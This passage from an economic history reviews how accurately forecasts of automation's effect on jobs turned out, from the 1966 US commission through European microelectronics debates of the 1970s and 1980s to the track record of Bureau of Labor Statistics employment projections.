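The other prediction, about who would benefit, depends on how a scorer measures a sharp fall. These are the annual unemployment rates for people aged 16 and over:

| Group | 1964 | 1965 | 1969 | Fall, 1964–69 (points) | Fall, 1964–69 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.7 | 33% |
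| White | 4.6% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 1.5 | 33% |
| Black and other nonwhite | 9.6% | 8.1% | 6.4% | 3.2 | 33% |
| Teenagers (16–19) | 16.2% | 14.8% | 12.2% | 4.0 | 25% |

The Council was right in percentage points, since unemployment fell most in the groups where it was highest. Proportionally, it fell exactly as much for nonwhite workers as for white workers and less for teenagers, so the relative disadvantages that concerned Killingsworth did not shrink. The commission preferred to compare people by schooling. In 1965, the unemployment rate fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent for workers with eight years of school or less and from 1.5 to 1.4 percent for college graduates. On that comparison, the Council was right both in percentage points and proportionally.

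The two sides could disagree about the same statistic. In early 1965, factory overtime was the highest since records began in 1956. Killingsworth took this partly as a sign that skilled workers were running short. At the same hearings, Nat Weinberg of the United Auto Workers calculated that a month's overtime equalled 1,177,000 full-time jobs. He wanted Congress to raise overtime pay from time and a half to double time so that employers would hire the unemployed instead. Employers went on hiring for four more years, but consumer price inflation rose from less than 2 percent in 1965 to more than 5 percent in 1969. The shortages Killingsworth described may have been real and pushed up prices without stopping unemployment from falling.

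### The 1966 commission on the pace of change

Congress set up the commission in August 1964, five months after the tax cut took effect. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM, and two union leaders who had testified in 1955, Walter Reuther of the auto workers and Joseph Beirne of the communications workers. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because IBM sold them.

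The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected both the idea that machines would soon make paid work obsolete and the complacent view that there was no problem. It reasoned that any great change in technology would show up in output per man-hour, the amount produced per hour of work. In the private economy, this had grown by 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year since 1947. Much of the acceleration was on farms. Outside farming, growth rose from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, an increase the commission called substantial but not a revolution.

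The commission's ten-year forecast relied on studies of how slowly inventions spread. Frank Lynn studied 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to first commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. Edwin Mansfield studied 12 innovations in four industries and estimated that it took about 14 years from invention to first use, then another 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to adopt the innovation. The commission concluded that most of the major discoveries likely to affect the economy by 1975 were already in recognisable commercial development, and it thought a sharp break in technical progress unlikely within the decade. The samples were small, but readers can check the reasoning behind the forecast.

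This forecast held, though not quite in the way the commission expected. The commission thought output per man-hour in the whole economy would keep growing at about 2.8 percent a year, perhaps accelerating moderately in the longer run. Instead, productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973, which neither *The Triple Revolution* nor the commission had warned of.

On unemployment, the commission agreed with the Council. It separated the general level of unemployment, which it thought depended mostly on demand, from the displacement of particular workers, in which technology was a major factor. It pictured the labour market as a queue, with the workers employers most want at the front. Employers hire from the front, and demand determines how far back they go. Schooling, age and race affect a worker's place in the queue but not how many people are left at the end. The model is therefore consistent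 with much of Killingsworth's evidence about who was unemployed, but not with his explanation of how many were. It is less convincing if employers run out of suitable workers and bid up wages before they reach the back of the queue, as he had warned. The commission saw this danger too. It thought demand alone could not end long-term unemployment without heavy pressure on prices, so it also proposed training, public jobs and income support.

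### Why output had to grow by more than 4 percent

A growing labour force needs more jobs each year, and rising productivity means that each job produces more. If people also work fewer hours, employers need more of them for the same output. To keep unemployment steady, output therefore has to grow at about this rate:

growth in the labour force + growth in output per hour − yearly fall in hours worked

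The commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 percent a year and output per hour by 2.8 percent. Hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Adding the first two figures and subtracting the third gives output growth of 4.3 to 4.4 percent a year. The commission rounded this to "in excess of 4 percent" and pointed out that the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent for long.

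The calculation works well for the years that had worried Congress. Output grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1953 to 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising. Unemployment rose from 2.9 to about 5.6 percent over those seven years, an average of just under 0.4 points a year. The reassurance looks far less comforting when the same calculation is applied to the future. If output grew by 3.5 percent a year, unemployment would rise by 0.8 or 0.9 points a year and could double from 4 to 8 percent in about five years, even if automation did not speed up.

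Growth did fall short, with output growing by only about 3 percent a year between 1965 and 1975, and the labour force grew faster than expected, by about 2.3 percent a year. On the commission's assumptions about productivity and hours, unemployment should have risen by some 17 percentage points, but it rose by 4, from 4.5 to 8.5 percent. The difference arose because output per worker grew by only about 1 percent a year, well under half the rate the commission had assumed, so a given amount of output needed many more people. This accounting does not establish cause, since slow productivity growth was probably one reason output grew so slowly.

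Reuther, Beirne and a third union president, Albert Hayes, signed the commission's report but complained, along with Anna Rosenberg Hoffman and the civil rights leader Whitney Young, that it "lacks the tone of urgency" the subject needed. They cited a rise of more than 50 percent in the trend rate of productivity growth and a similar rise in labour force growth. The productivity figure is right for the whole private economy, but that includes farms. They thought the problems were economically soluble and blamed a lack of political will. The electricity executive Philip Sporn, joined by Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, made the opposite complaint, that the report said too little about the benefits of technology. The union leaders were wrong to expect productivity to keep growing fast but right about the labour force, which grew even faster than the commission had assumed. Black unemployment,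 which they had named as a reason for haste, was still about twice the white rate at the end of the decade.

### The projections for 1975

The commission asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to project employment in 1975 and told it to assume that neither the public nor its officials would allow another period of slow growth in demand. BLS assumed 3 percent unemployment, but the actual rate was 8.5 percent because of a recession that lasted from late 1973 to early 1975. The 1974 column below shows employment before most of the job losses, in millions of workers.

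| Group | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual 1974 | Actual 1975 | Error in level, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employment | 70.4 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 5% too high |
| Manufacturing | 17.26 | 19.74 | 20.08 | 18.32 | 8% too high |
| Operatives | 12.9 | 14.8 | 13.92 | 12.86 | 15% too high |
| Labourers, except farm and mine | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.38 | 4.13 | 10% too low |
| Farm workers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.05 | 2.94 | 19% too high |

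The comparison is inexact. The commission counted workers aged 14 and over, and BLS raised the minimum age to 16 in 1967, which removed about a million people from the 1964 total. BLS also changed its occupational categories in 1971 and later revised its 1975 total employment figure up to 85.8 million. The manufacturing figures come from employers' payrolls and the others from a household survey.

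None of these projections can be scored as stated, because they assumed 3 percent unemployment and the economy never came near that in 1975. As a newspaper reader would have understood it, the projection of total employment held in part, since employment rose a great deal but by several million less than projected. A simple extension of the earlier trend does about as well. The commission reported that employment had risen by 1.1 million a year from 1960 to 1965, and continuing at that pace from 1964 gives 82.5 million for 1975, which is 3 percent too low.

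The error of 3.9 million in total employment combines two mistakes that partly offset each other. Employment of 88.7 million at 3 percent unemployment implies a labour force of 91.4 million, but the actual labour force was 92.6 million. If 3 percent of those people had been unemployed, 89.8 million would have had jobs. Actual employment was about 5 million lower than that because unemployment was higher than assumed, and the larger labour force offset about 1 million of the shortfall. Fullerton (1982), in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, describes earlier BLS projections that also underestimated the labour force. Evaluations of the projections for 1970 and 1975 both found that BLS had expected too few people overall, with too many men and too few women.

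The choice of year matters most for manufacturing. In 1974, factories already employed more people than BLS had projected for 1975. They cut almost 1.8 million jobs over the following year, but by 1978 they employed more people than in 1974. The recession accounts for the whole shortfall in 1975, since employment should not have recovered so quickly if machines had permanently replaced those workers.

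The recession does not account for the miss on operatives. BLS projected that their number would rise by 1.9 million from 1964 to 1975. By 1974 it had risen by only 1.0 million, and even in 1979, after a long recovery, there were 14.5 million operatives, fewer than BLS had projected for 1975. In 1974 factories had more workers than expected while the economy had fewer operatives than expected, which fits with machines taking over operatives' tasks. New occupational categories and managers reorganising the work may also explain some of the shortfall. The number of operatives in 1975 was almost exactly the same as in 1964, so the projection failed for that year. It partly held if scored against 1974 to avoid the recession.

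The commission also assured less skilled workers that overall demand for them would not decrease by 1975. This held for labourers, whose number rose by about half a million despite the recession, although BLS had expected it to stay roughly the same. The number of farm workers fell by nearly 1.5 million, but BLS had projected a decline only about 60 percent as large.

Comparing shares of employment partly removes the effect of the recession. Across the commission's nine broad occupational groups, the dissimilarity index is 2.4 for the BLS projection and 6.4 if the 1964 shares are left unchanged. BLS therefore predicted how jobs would be divided much better than a forecast of no change. It projected that professional and technical workers would make up 14.9 percent of employment, and they made up 15.0 percent. Carey and Kasunic (1982) judged the bureau's ten-year occupational projections for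 1975 slightly more accurate than those for 1980.

The commission's warning about nonwhite unemployment has to be scored on the rate itself as well as its ratio to the national rate. It calculated that if nonwhite workers kept the same proportion of jobs in each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If their recent progress continued, it would still be about two and a half times the national rate. The actual rate in 1975 was 13.9 percent, about 1.6 times the national rate. That ratio was lower than in either calculation, but the rate had risen from 9.8 percent in 1964, partly because a recession raises everybody's rate.

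### Was it the fault of policy?

The commission wrote that if unemployment crept up in the future, it would be "the fault of public policy, not the fault of technological change". Unemployment more than doubled between 1966 and 1975, so the commission's claims about technology and policy need separate verdicts.

The assurance about technology held up. If automation had been destroying jobs faster than the economy could replace them, output per worker should have grown unusually fast as unemployment rose. Instead, output per worker grew slowly, and the factory jobs came back. Operatives lost ground, but that was displacement within one occupation, which the commission had expected technology to cause.

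The part about policy is harder to score, because the commission considered only two causes of high unemployment, technology and policy. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, which raised inflation and reduced what households could spend on other things. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept interest rates high to fight the inflation, and economists still disagree about how much each contributed to the recession. The commission's wording also makes its assurance about technology harder to test. It attributes high unemployment to bad policy, so only separate evidence on productivity could have proved the assurance wrong.

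There is a stronger case for blaming government policy for the earlier rise in unemployment. The commission had urged the country never to let "wartime prosperity" give way to peacetime unemployment, and had asked for an unemployment rate of 3.5 percent or lower by the start of 1967, a level not reached until 1968. The government then restrained spending and credit to slow inflation while it was bringing troops home from Vietnam, and unemployment rose from 3.5 percent in 1969 to 5.9 percent in 1971, two years before the oil shock.

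## Scoring the microelectronics debate of the late 1970s and 1980s

The microprocessor, a computer's central processor on a single chip, went on sale in 1971, and by 1978 several European governments wanted to know how it would affect employment. Their economies were in a slump. France and Britain each had about 1.4 million unemployed, and ministers who feared inflation were unwilling to stimulate demand as Washington had in 1964. Zeman (1979), in *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada*, reviewed the debate in ten countries and found near panic in Western Europe but little discussion in the United States. Zeman thought the 1966 commission had persuaded Americans that growth would create enough jobs.

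### The French report of 1978

In a 1978 report to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, published in English as *The Computerization of Society*, Nora and Minc (1980) predicted that French services would soon stop absorbing people who could not find work elsewhere. For two decades productivity had risen quickly on farms and in factories, while services, where it rose slowly, had taken on the extra workers. They expected computers linked by telephone lines and satellites to raise productivity just as quickly in services.

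They estimated job losses for only two industries. Banks could reduce employment by up to 30 percent over ten years, and insurers by about 30 percent. They foresaw massive effects on France's 800,000 secretaries but gave no figure. Large industrial firms would grow without hiring, so any new industrial jobs would come from small and medium-sized businesses. They gave no figure for total employment either, saying it would depend on whether productivity rose faster than the new markets that more competitive firms might win.

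Nora and Minc wrote that banks would avoid hiring, not that they would dismiss anyone, but many readers misunderstood their 30 percent figure. Even Zeman describes it as a forecast that 30 percent of bank and insurance employees would be redundant. French banks had been adding 5 to 10 percent to their staff each year. A bank with 100 employees that needed 5 percent more every year would need 163 after ten years, and saving 30 percent of those would leave it with 114. Its staff would shrink only if its workload grew by less than 3.6 percent a year.

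Two critics, Carré and Le Moigne, then applied the 30 percent to the 12 million people they expected to be working in services by 1985. They rounded the result up to 4 million and added the existing unemployed to get 5.4 million. They meant this as a reason to distrust the report, but Nora and Minc had declined to extend their estimate to all services because they could not measure the effect. The French statistical institute's most pessimistic projection for 1985 was 2.7 million unemployed, and the actual number was about 2.4 million.

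Nora and Minc's view of total employment cannot be scored, because it would fit either a rise or a fall. They were broadly right about banks, where the rapid hiring of the 1970s stopped. They were also right that large industrial firms would not add workers, though industry as a whole shed far more jobs than they expected. Their central claim about services was wrong. French services added well over a million jobs in the following ten years, many in health and education, where Nora and Minc had advised the government to look for new employment.

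The official assurance that Nora and Minc questioned did worse. France's Seventh Plan, the government's economic programme for 1976 to 1980, promised 215,000 more jobs in industry, but industry lost jobs. They had warned that computerization put the plan's targets at risk, though French steel, shipbuilding and textiles were in trouble for reasons that had little to do with computers.

### British ministers and the forecasts of mass unemployment

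British ministers avoided numbers. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of debates, John Golding, a junior employment minister, told Parliament in May 1978 that the government was "fully determined" to use the wealth from new technology to expand employment in other sectors. This policy promise had no date or amount, and Golding's party lost power a year later. In December, he said that nobody could forecast how many jobs microelectronics would create or destroy (Hansard, 1978). He called the government "neither complacent nor unduly pessimistic" and warned that failing to keep up with foreign competitors could cause mass unemployment.

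Golding's warning is hard to refute because high unemployment could be blamed on Britain adapting too slowly, and low unemployment credited to its having adapted. Unemployment rose to more than 3 million, but scoring the warning would have required defining beforehand how fast Britain had to adopt the new technology.

The government's think tank, the Central Policy Review Staff, gave firmer advice. Carolyn Hayman, one of its economists, argued in November 1978 that forecasts of 3 to 5 million unemployed overestimated how fast microelectronics would spread and underestimated new uses for it. According to Zeman's summary, Hayman found that word processors more than doubled a typist's output, which could in theory halve the number of typists, but that offices did not automatically cut staff to match. Hayman accepted that makers of telephone exchanges would need only a tenth of their direct labour.

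Harman's socialist pamphlet *Is a Machine After Your Job?* collects opposing press forecasts. Hayman had told the *Observer* that service industries could keep absorbing displaced workers, whereas George Ray of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research thought services might lose 1¼ million jobs in twelve years. The pamphlet also quotes a *Sunday Times* report of June 1978 about "a nagging fear in and around the cabinet" that services would not provide enough jobs, which suggests that ministers were less confident in private than in Parliament. British services employed over 2 million more people in 1990 than in 1978, so Hayman was right and Ray was wrong. Many of the new jobs were part-time and went to women, so they did little for the men who had left the factories.

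The best-known warning came from two trade union officials, Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, in *The Collapse of Work* (1979). They argued that microelectronics raised productivity without creating new goods or services, so employment had to fall. Zeman gives two dates for their forecast of 5 million unemployed, 1990 in the summary and the end of the century in a passage quoted from the book. The forecast was wrong for both dates, since Britain had about 2 million unemployed in 1990 and about 1.6 million in 2000. In the quoted passage, Jenkins and Sherman predicted about 5 million unemployed even if Britain embraced the technology, and up to 5.5 million if it rejected it.

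They also published job figures for 27 industries, so their claims are easier to score than any minister's. The table adds up their manufacturing rows and compares them with the number of employees in Great Britain, in millions. The actual figures are rounded to the nearest half million because statisticians have revised the series several times.

| | 1978 | 1983 forecast | 1983 actual | 1993 forecast | 1993 actual | 2003 forecast | 2003 actual |
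|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 22.4 | 21.3 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 17.1 | 25 |
| Manufacturing | 7.2 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Everything else | 15.2 | 14.4 | 15 | 13.0 | 17.5 | 12.6 | 21.5 |

After five years Jenkins and Sherman looked too optimistic. After 25 years their forecast of total employment was almost a third too low, even though they had underestimated the loss of factory jobs. They were wrong about services, expecting insurance, banking and finance to shrink from 1.14 million employees to 650,000 by 2003, and shops and wholesalers to lose 40 percent of their staff. Both sectors grew instead. Banks and insurers employed more people in 1990 than in 1980, and the wider category of finance and business services grew from about 1.7 million to 2.7 million between 1981 and 1990. Microelectronics also created new goods and services, from home computers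 to mobile phones, contrary to their premise.

The accuracy of other British forecasts in Zeman's review depends just as heavily on the date. The University of Warwick predicted in 1978 that unemployment would reach 10 percent by 1982, and it did. Iann Barron and Ray Curnow predicted 16 percent by 1990, but the rate that year was about 7 percent. Tom Stonier thought that within 30 years no more than a tenth of the population would have jobs in the present sense. In 2009, just after a banking crisis, nearly half of all British residents, including children and pensioners, were in work.

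In 1976 the German company Siemens estimated that automation could eliminate 40 percent of office work. Jenkins and Sherman turned this estimate into a prediction that 40 percent of office jobs would be under threat by 1990, but West Germany had more salaried staff in 1990 than in 1976. In the 1970s, Swedish statisticians also forecast office job losses, but Zeman reports that office employment in Sweden kept rising.

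### Australia's Myers inquiry and Barry Jones

The Australian government appointed a committee under Rupert Myers, a university vice-chancellor, after a 1978 dispute over computerized telephone exchanges. In 1980 the committee found that technology had not been a major cause of Australia's unemployment. It favoured adopting new technology, with a safety net for workers who lost their jobs to it. Barry Jones, a Labor member of parliament, disagreed in *Sleepers, Wake!* (1982). He expected an information economy to need less labour, and proposed income support that would let people choose whether to stay in the workforce.

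The Myers committee was right about total employment, though this was in doubt for several years. Unemployment rose from about 6 percent in 1980 to about 10 percent in 1983, fell to about 6 percent by 1989 and then reached about 11 percent in the next recession. Employment nevertheless grew from about 6.3 million to 7.8 million between 1980 and 1990. Jones later summarized the book's thesis as the possibility that people would live much longer and work "a good deal less". They did live longer, but a larger share of Australian adults had jobs in 2000 than in 1982. Men's participation fell, but women's rose by more.

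Jones became science minister in 1983, in a government that did not take up the income proposal. That does not excuse the forecast, because income support would have helped people to work less. Jones was more accurate about the kinds of work people would do, and regarded the 1991 census as confirmation that employment was moving towards information and services.

### American forecasts to 2000

Americans returned to the question when unemployment rose in the early 1980s. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, called the probability of a long-run increase in unemployment unknown (GAO 1982). In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin tried to calculate automation's effect on jobs with an input-output model, the method for which Leontief had won a Nobel prize.

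An input-output model records what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its product. Suppose $100,000 of cars requires $30,000 of steel, carmakers need one worker per $100,000 of output, and steelmakers need two. The cars take 1 worker in the car factory and 0.6 in the steelworks. If robots halve the carmaker's labour, the total falls from 1.6 to 1.1, plus whatever labour goes into making the robots. In matrix form, total output is x = (I − A)⁻¹y, where A holds each industry's purchases from the others per dollar of output and y is what final customers buy. Multiplying x by the number of workers in each occupation that each industry needs per unit of output gives employment by occupation.

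Leontief and Duchin ran the model once with no automation beyond the 1980 level and again with rapid automation. In the rapid case, the economy needed more than 20 million fewer workers in 2000, or about 12 percent, to produce the same goods. The calculation holds final demand fixed, so cheaper goods cannot lead anyone to buy more, which removes the main way that work comes back. The result is therefore not a forecast of 20 million lost jobs. The labor saving is also modest, at about 0.6 percent a year over twenty years, while actual output per hour in American business outside farming grew more than twice as fast. Unemployment in 2000 was 4 percent.

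Their forecasts of how jobs would divide among occupations can be scored more directly, against the household survey for 2000:

| Share of US employment | 1978 | Forecast for 2000 | Actual 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 15.6% | 19.8% | 18.8% |
| Managers | 9.5% | 7.2% | 14.6% |
| Clerical workers | 17.8% | 11.4% | 13.8% |

The forecast for professionals was good. The one for managers went in the wrong direction. The clerical forecast got the direction right but too early, and by more than the table suggests, because statisticians had meanwhile moved cashiers from clerical work to sales. With cashiers put back, the clerical share in 2000 would be about 16 percent. Leontief and Duchin also expected production workers to keep their share of employment, since factories would be busy building computers and other equipment. That share fell from about a third to about a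 quarter. (Official projections of clerical work had their own troubles.)

A panel of the US National Academies gave the decade's firmest assurance, concluding in the *Findings* chapter of *Technology and Employment* (1987) that recent and prospective technological change would "not produce significant increases in total unemployment", although individuals would face painful and costly adjustments. The panel also advised treating most forecasts for particular industries or occupations with considerable scepticism, and the Leontief and Duchin results support that advice.

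The panel's assurance held. Unemployment fell from 6.2 percent in 1987 to 4.9 percent in 1997, and the share of adults with jobs, a harder test than the number of jobs, rose from 61.5 to 63.8 percent. The claim about individuals also held, since many laid-off workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. On manufacturing, the panel blamed the high dollar and weak growth abroad more than technology. After the dollar fell, factory employment stayed close to its 1987 level of 17.5 million until 2000. It then dropped by more than 5 million in ten years, so a score given after 25 years would be less favorable than one given after ten.

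*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) helps explain why the reassuring forecasts took time to look right. American payrolls grew by 37.4 million jobs between 1978 and 1998. Firms that already existed in 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs, while newer ones gained 43.1 million. In industries more exposed to automation patents, older firms fell behind early. For each standard deviation of exposure, their employment in 1982 was lower by 5 percent of the industry's 1978 total, while newer firms made up less than 1 percent. By 1998 the newer firms seem to have made up more than half of the shortfall, but that estimate is smaller than its margin of error. Because the figures track firms, they cannot show whether a worker who left an old firm found a job at a new one.

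### Recession, exchange rates and imports

Microelectronics spread through industry during the worst recession since the 1930s. Oil prices more than doubled in 1979 and 1980, and central banks responded to the resulting inflation by raising interest rates to as much as 17 percent in Britain and nearly 20 percent in the United States. High rates attracted foreign money, which pushed up sterling until early 1981 and the dollar until 1985. The stronger currencies made British and American factory goods more expensive abroad and imports cheaper at home. Each of these changes reduced employment in the same industries that were buying computers and robots.

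Governments made little attempt to separate the causes. In July 1979 a Labour member asked the employment minister Jim Lester to compile figures on unemployment due to microprocessors. Lester answered, according to Hansard (1979), that statistics on unemployment by cause would not be practicable, and added that failing to adopt the technology was the greater threat. He therefore ranked two causes of unemployment immediately after explaining that nobody could measure either. (His questioner pointed out that France was already compiling such figures.)

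Comparing jobs with output gives a rough indication of whether machines replaced workers in British manufacturing. If they had done so while sales held steady, employment would have fallen but output would not. Between 1979 and 1981 both fell by about a seventh, which points to lost sales. By 1987, however, factories were producing as much as in 1979 with about 2 million fewer employees. The slump explains when the jobs were lost, but they did not return because productivity had risen. New technology was only one source of that rise. Managers also closed their least efficient plants, reduced staffing levels that weakened unions could no longer defend, and contracted out cleaning and catering, which moved jobs from manufacturing to services in the statistics.

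The American panel applied the 1966 commission's test, growth in output per hour, and found that this growth had been well below its post-war average over the previous decade. The panel acknowledged that statisticians might be measuring service industries badly. The test can also miss machines quickly replacing people in a few industries, because average growth for the whole economy can stay low while that happens.

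Automation in one country can also appear as import competition in another. Japanese companies increased their output of colour televisions from 8.4 million in 1972 to 10.5 million in 1976. According to union figures that Zeman reproduces, the seven largest makers cut their television workforce over those years from about 47,900 to 25,700, partly by using electronic components that needed less assembly. These cuts were due to automation in Japan, but any tally would have counted an American or British worker who lost a job to cheaper Japanese sets as losing it to imports. Ministers had a point when they said that refusing the technology would lead to job losses, though firms that adopted it cut jobs too.

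The Swiss consultancy Prognos forecast that West German unemployment in 1990 would be 4 percent without microelectronics and about 12 percent with it. The actual rate was 5 to 7 percent, depending on the definition. The higher forecast depended on productivity growth rising to about 6 percent a year, but in the 1980s it was closer to 2 percent.

### What most of the forecasters missed

Forecasters on both sides mainly argued about the number of jobs. Few asked what would happen to clerks, machine operators and others in the middle of the pay scale, whose jobs were growing more slowly than those above and below them. Autor's 2015 article reports that sales, office, production and operative jobs fell from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning, in *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2007), found the same pattern in Britain from the 1970s, as the best-paid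 and worst-paid occupations grew and those in between declined. The American Interest, looking back at the automation scare of the 1960s, dates the first obvious signs of this shift to just after the recession of 1973–74, when Americans had stopped worrying about automation.

The National Academies panel came close to the subject but missed it. It projected no "uniform upgrading or downgrading" of job skills. This was accurate, because skills can rise at the top and fall at the bottom while the average barely moves, but a projection about the average gave no warning to workers such as bookkeepers. The panel also concluded that technology did not appear responsible for rising inequality of household incomes, and pointed instead to changes in families and the workforce. But household income depends on who lives with whom, so it is a poor measure of technology's effect on individual pay. The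 panel had noticed that the financial return to education was rising, and took this to show the importance of basic skills.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane offered an explanation in 2003. They divided jobs into tasks and asked which tasks a programmer could write down as explicit rules. A computer can follow rules for adding up invoices or repeating a movement on an assembly line, so as computers became cheaper, firms bought them to do this routine work. Tasks that needed judgement or persuasion became more valuable, because an analyst with instant figures can do more analysis. Computers had little direct effect on cleaning offices or caring for patients, which were hard to write down as rules. Many routine jobs paid middling wages, so their loss left fewer jobs in the middle of the wage range.

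To test this, they matched census and survey data from 1960 to 1998 with official descriptions of what each occupation involved. Routine work declined most in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and the shift also appeared within individual occupations and among workers with the same schooling. They estimated that the changes in tasks could explain about 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. The evidence is a correlation, and other changes may have contributed, such as managers reorganizing their offices when they bought computers. The job descriptions were also coarse and sometimes out of date.

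Rival explanations for the rise in wage inequality emphasize institutions such as unions and the minimum wage. The share of American employees in unions fell from 20 percent in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 2000. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, and inflation reduced its value by more than a quarter. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld estimated in 2011 that union decline accounted for about a third of the growth in wage inequality among men between 1973 and 2007, and about a fifth among women. David Card and John DiNardo had objected to the computer explanation in 2002 because inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s and then levelled off as computers spread through offices.

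Comparing countries partly separates the two accounts. Middle-paid jobs shrank across most of Western Europe, including in countries with strong unions and high minimum wages, as one would expect if the cause was a technology that every country was buying. Pay became much more unequal in the United States and Britain than in France or West Germany during the 1980s, which fits the institutional account better. Technology seems to have had more influence on which jobs disappeared, and institutions on how much workers in the remaining jobs lost.

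Trade is a stronger rival explanation for the loss of factory jobs. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that competition from Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. When they later compared local labour markets, they found that places competing with Chinese goods lost jobs overall, while in places with many routine jobs workers mostly moved between occupations. The finding about routine jobs supports the assurances about total employment, but those assurances left out the movement between occupations. Much of the Chinese competition came after 2000, too late to account for the thinning that had begun in the 1970s.

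### Labour's share of income

Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the task account to labour's share of income. They estimated that between 1947 and 1987, machines taking over tasks reduced demand for American labour by about 0.48 percent a year, while new tasks raised it by about 0.47 percent, almost offsetting the loss. Between 1987 and 2017, the reduction was about 0.70 percent a year and the increase about 0.35 percent. That left a net loss of about 0.35 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent over thirty years, before counting the gains from higher productivity.

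Their method takes the change in each industry's labour share, removes the part that changing prices of labour and capital would explain, and counts the rest as a change in tasks. If employers pay less because a union has collapsed, the industry's labour share falls and the method can count the fall as automation. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin argued in 2013 that moving labour-intensive work abroad was the leading explanation for the decline in the American labour share. They also found that about a third of the fall in the official figure came from how statisticians treat the self-employed.

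The starting date matters for the labour share as well. In France, wages were about 74 percent of companies' value added in 1982 and about 66 percent by the end of the decade. Starting from 1982 makes the fall look larger, because wages had kept rising after the oil shocks while profits shrank. Most of the decline followed the government's decision in 1982 and 1983 to stop pay rising automatically with prices, so computers are an unlikely main cause. In the United States most of the fall came after 2000, so someone who scored the 1987 panel after ten years would have found labour's share almost unchanged.

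## Checking official job projections against outcomes

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published job projections since 1960, usually every two years. Its economists have reviewed many of them after the target year to work out what they got wrong, producing a record of self-evaluation that spans about sixty years. Most people who forecast employment in the 1970s and 1980s did so only once and left others to check the results.

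### How the bureau builds a projection

Before 1960, the BLS career handbook described each occupation's prospects only in words, based on the judgement of the analyst who covered it. Since the mid-1960s, Rosenthal explains, BLS has made its projections in three steps, starting with the whole economy and ending with individual occupations.

BLS first projects the labour force. It takes the Census Bureau's population projections by age and sex and multiplies each group by the share it expects to be working or looking for work. It then subtracts an assumed number of unemployed people to get total employment, and all later figures must be consistent with that total.

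BLS then projects how much each industry will produce. It divides expected spending among consumers, investors, government and foreign buyers, and uses an input-output model like Leontief and Duchin's to find how much steel, rubber or electricity that spending requires. It uses expected output per hour of work to estimate how many workers each industry will need.

Last, analysts project the staffing pattern, the share of an industry's workers in each occupation. They start from the latest survey and adjust the shares for new technology and changes in how firms organise work. Suppose an industry employs 200,000 people, including 10,000 typists (5 percent). BLS expects the industry to grow by a fifth and word processors to cut the typists' share to 4.5 percent. It therefore projects 240,000 × 0.045 = 10,800 typists, an increase, even though the analyst correctly expected machines to take over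 some of the typing. If the share instead falls to 2.5 percent, only 6,000 typists will be left.

BLS repeats this calculation across a table that had 258 industries and 491 occupations for the 1988–2000 projections. It treats a few occupations differently. For example, it projects the number of schoolteachers from the number of children and the usual number of pupils per teacher.

### Total employment

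Rosenthal compared five sets of projections with what happened and found errors in total employment of 0 to 5.6 percent. There are four later evaluations. The first is Alpert and Auyer's *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (2003), and the other three are in *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, a scorecard on the BLS website. The errors in the last three rows are calculated from the two growth rates.

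| Projection | Projected growth | Actual growth | Error in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 20% | 20% | 0.0% |
| 1960–75 | 33% | 31% | 3.2% too high |
| 1968–80 | 25% | 31% | 4.4% too low |
| 1980–90 | 19% | 20% | 0.9% too low |
| 1984–95 | 15% | 22% | 5.6% too low |
| 1988–2000 | 15.3% | 21.7% | 5.3% too low |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 6.6% too high |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 2.1% too low |
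| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 5.7% too low |

The error for 1975 is smaller than the 5 percent calculated earlier from the 1966 commission's figures, probably because the evaluators took 14- and 15-year-olds out of the projection. A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than BLS's projection only for 2006–16, which included the deep recession of 2007–09. BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 figures, so the record leaves out the worst target year.

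Labour force totals are fairly predictable because almost everybody who will be working in ten years has already been born. In 1989 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) correctly projected that the labour force would grow by 1.2 percent a year until 2000. Stekler and Thomas note that repeating the growth of the previous 12 years would have given 2 percent. BLS was also lucky that two errors offset each other, since the Census Bureau had projected too few people and BLS had expected too many of them to work. With the right population figures, its projection would have been 3.8 million too high instead of 0.2 million. In later projections, BLS expected the Census Bureau's population figures for 2006, 2008 and 2010 to be too low, and deliberately adjusted its participation rates to compensate.

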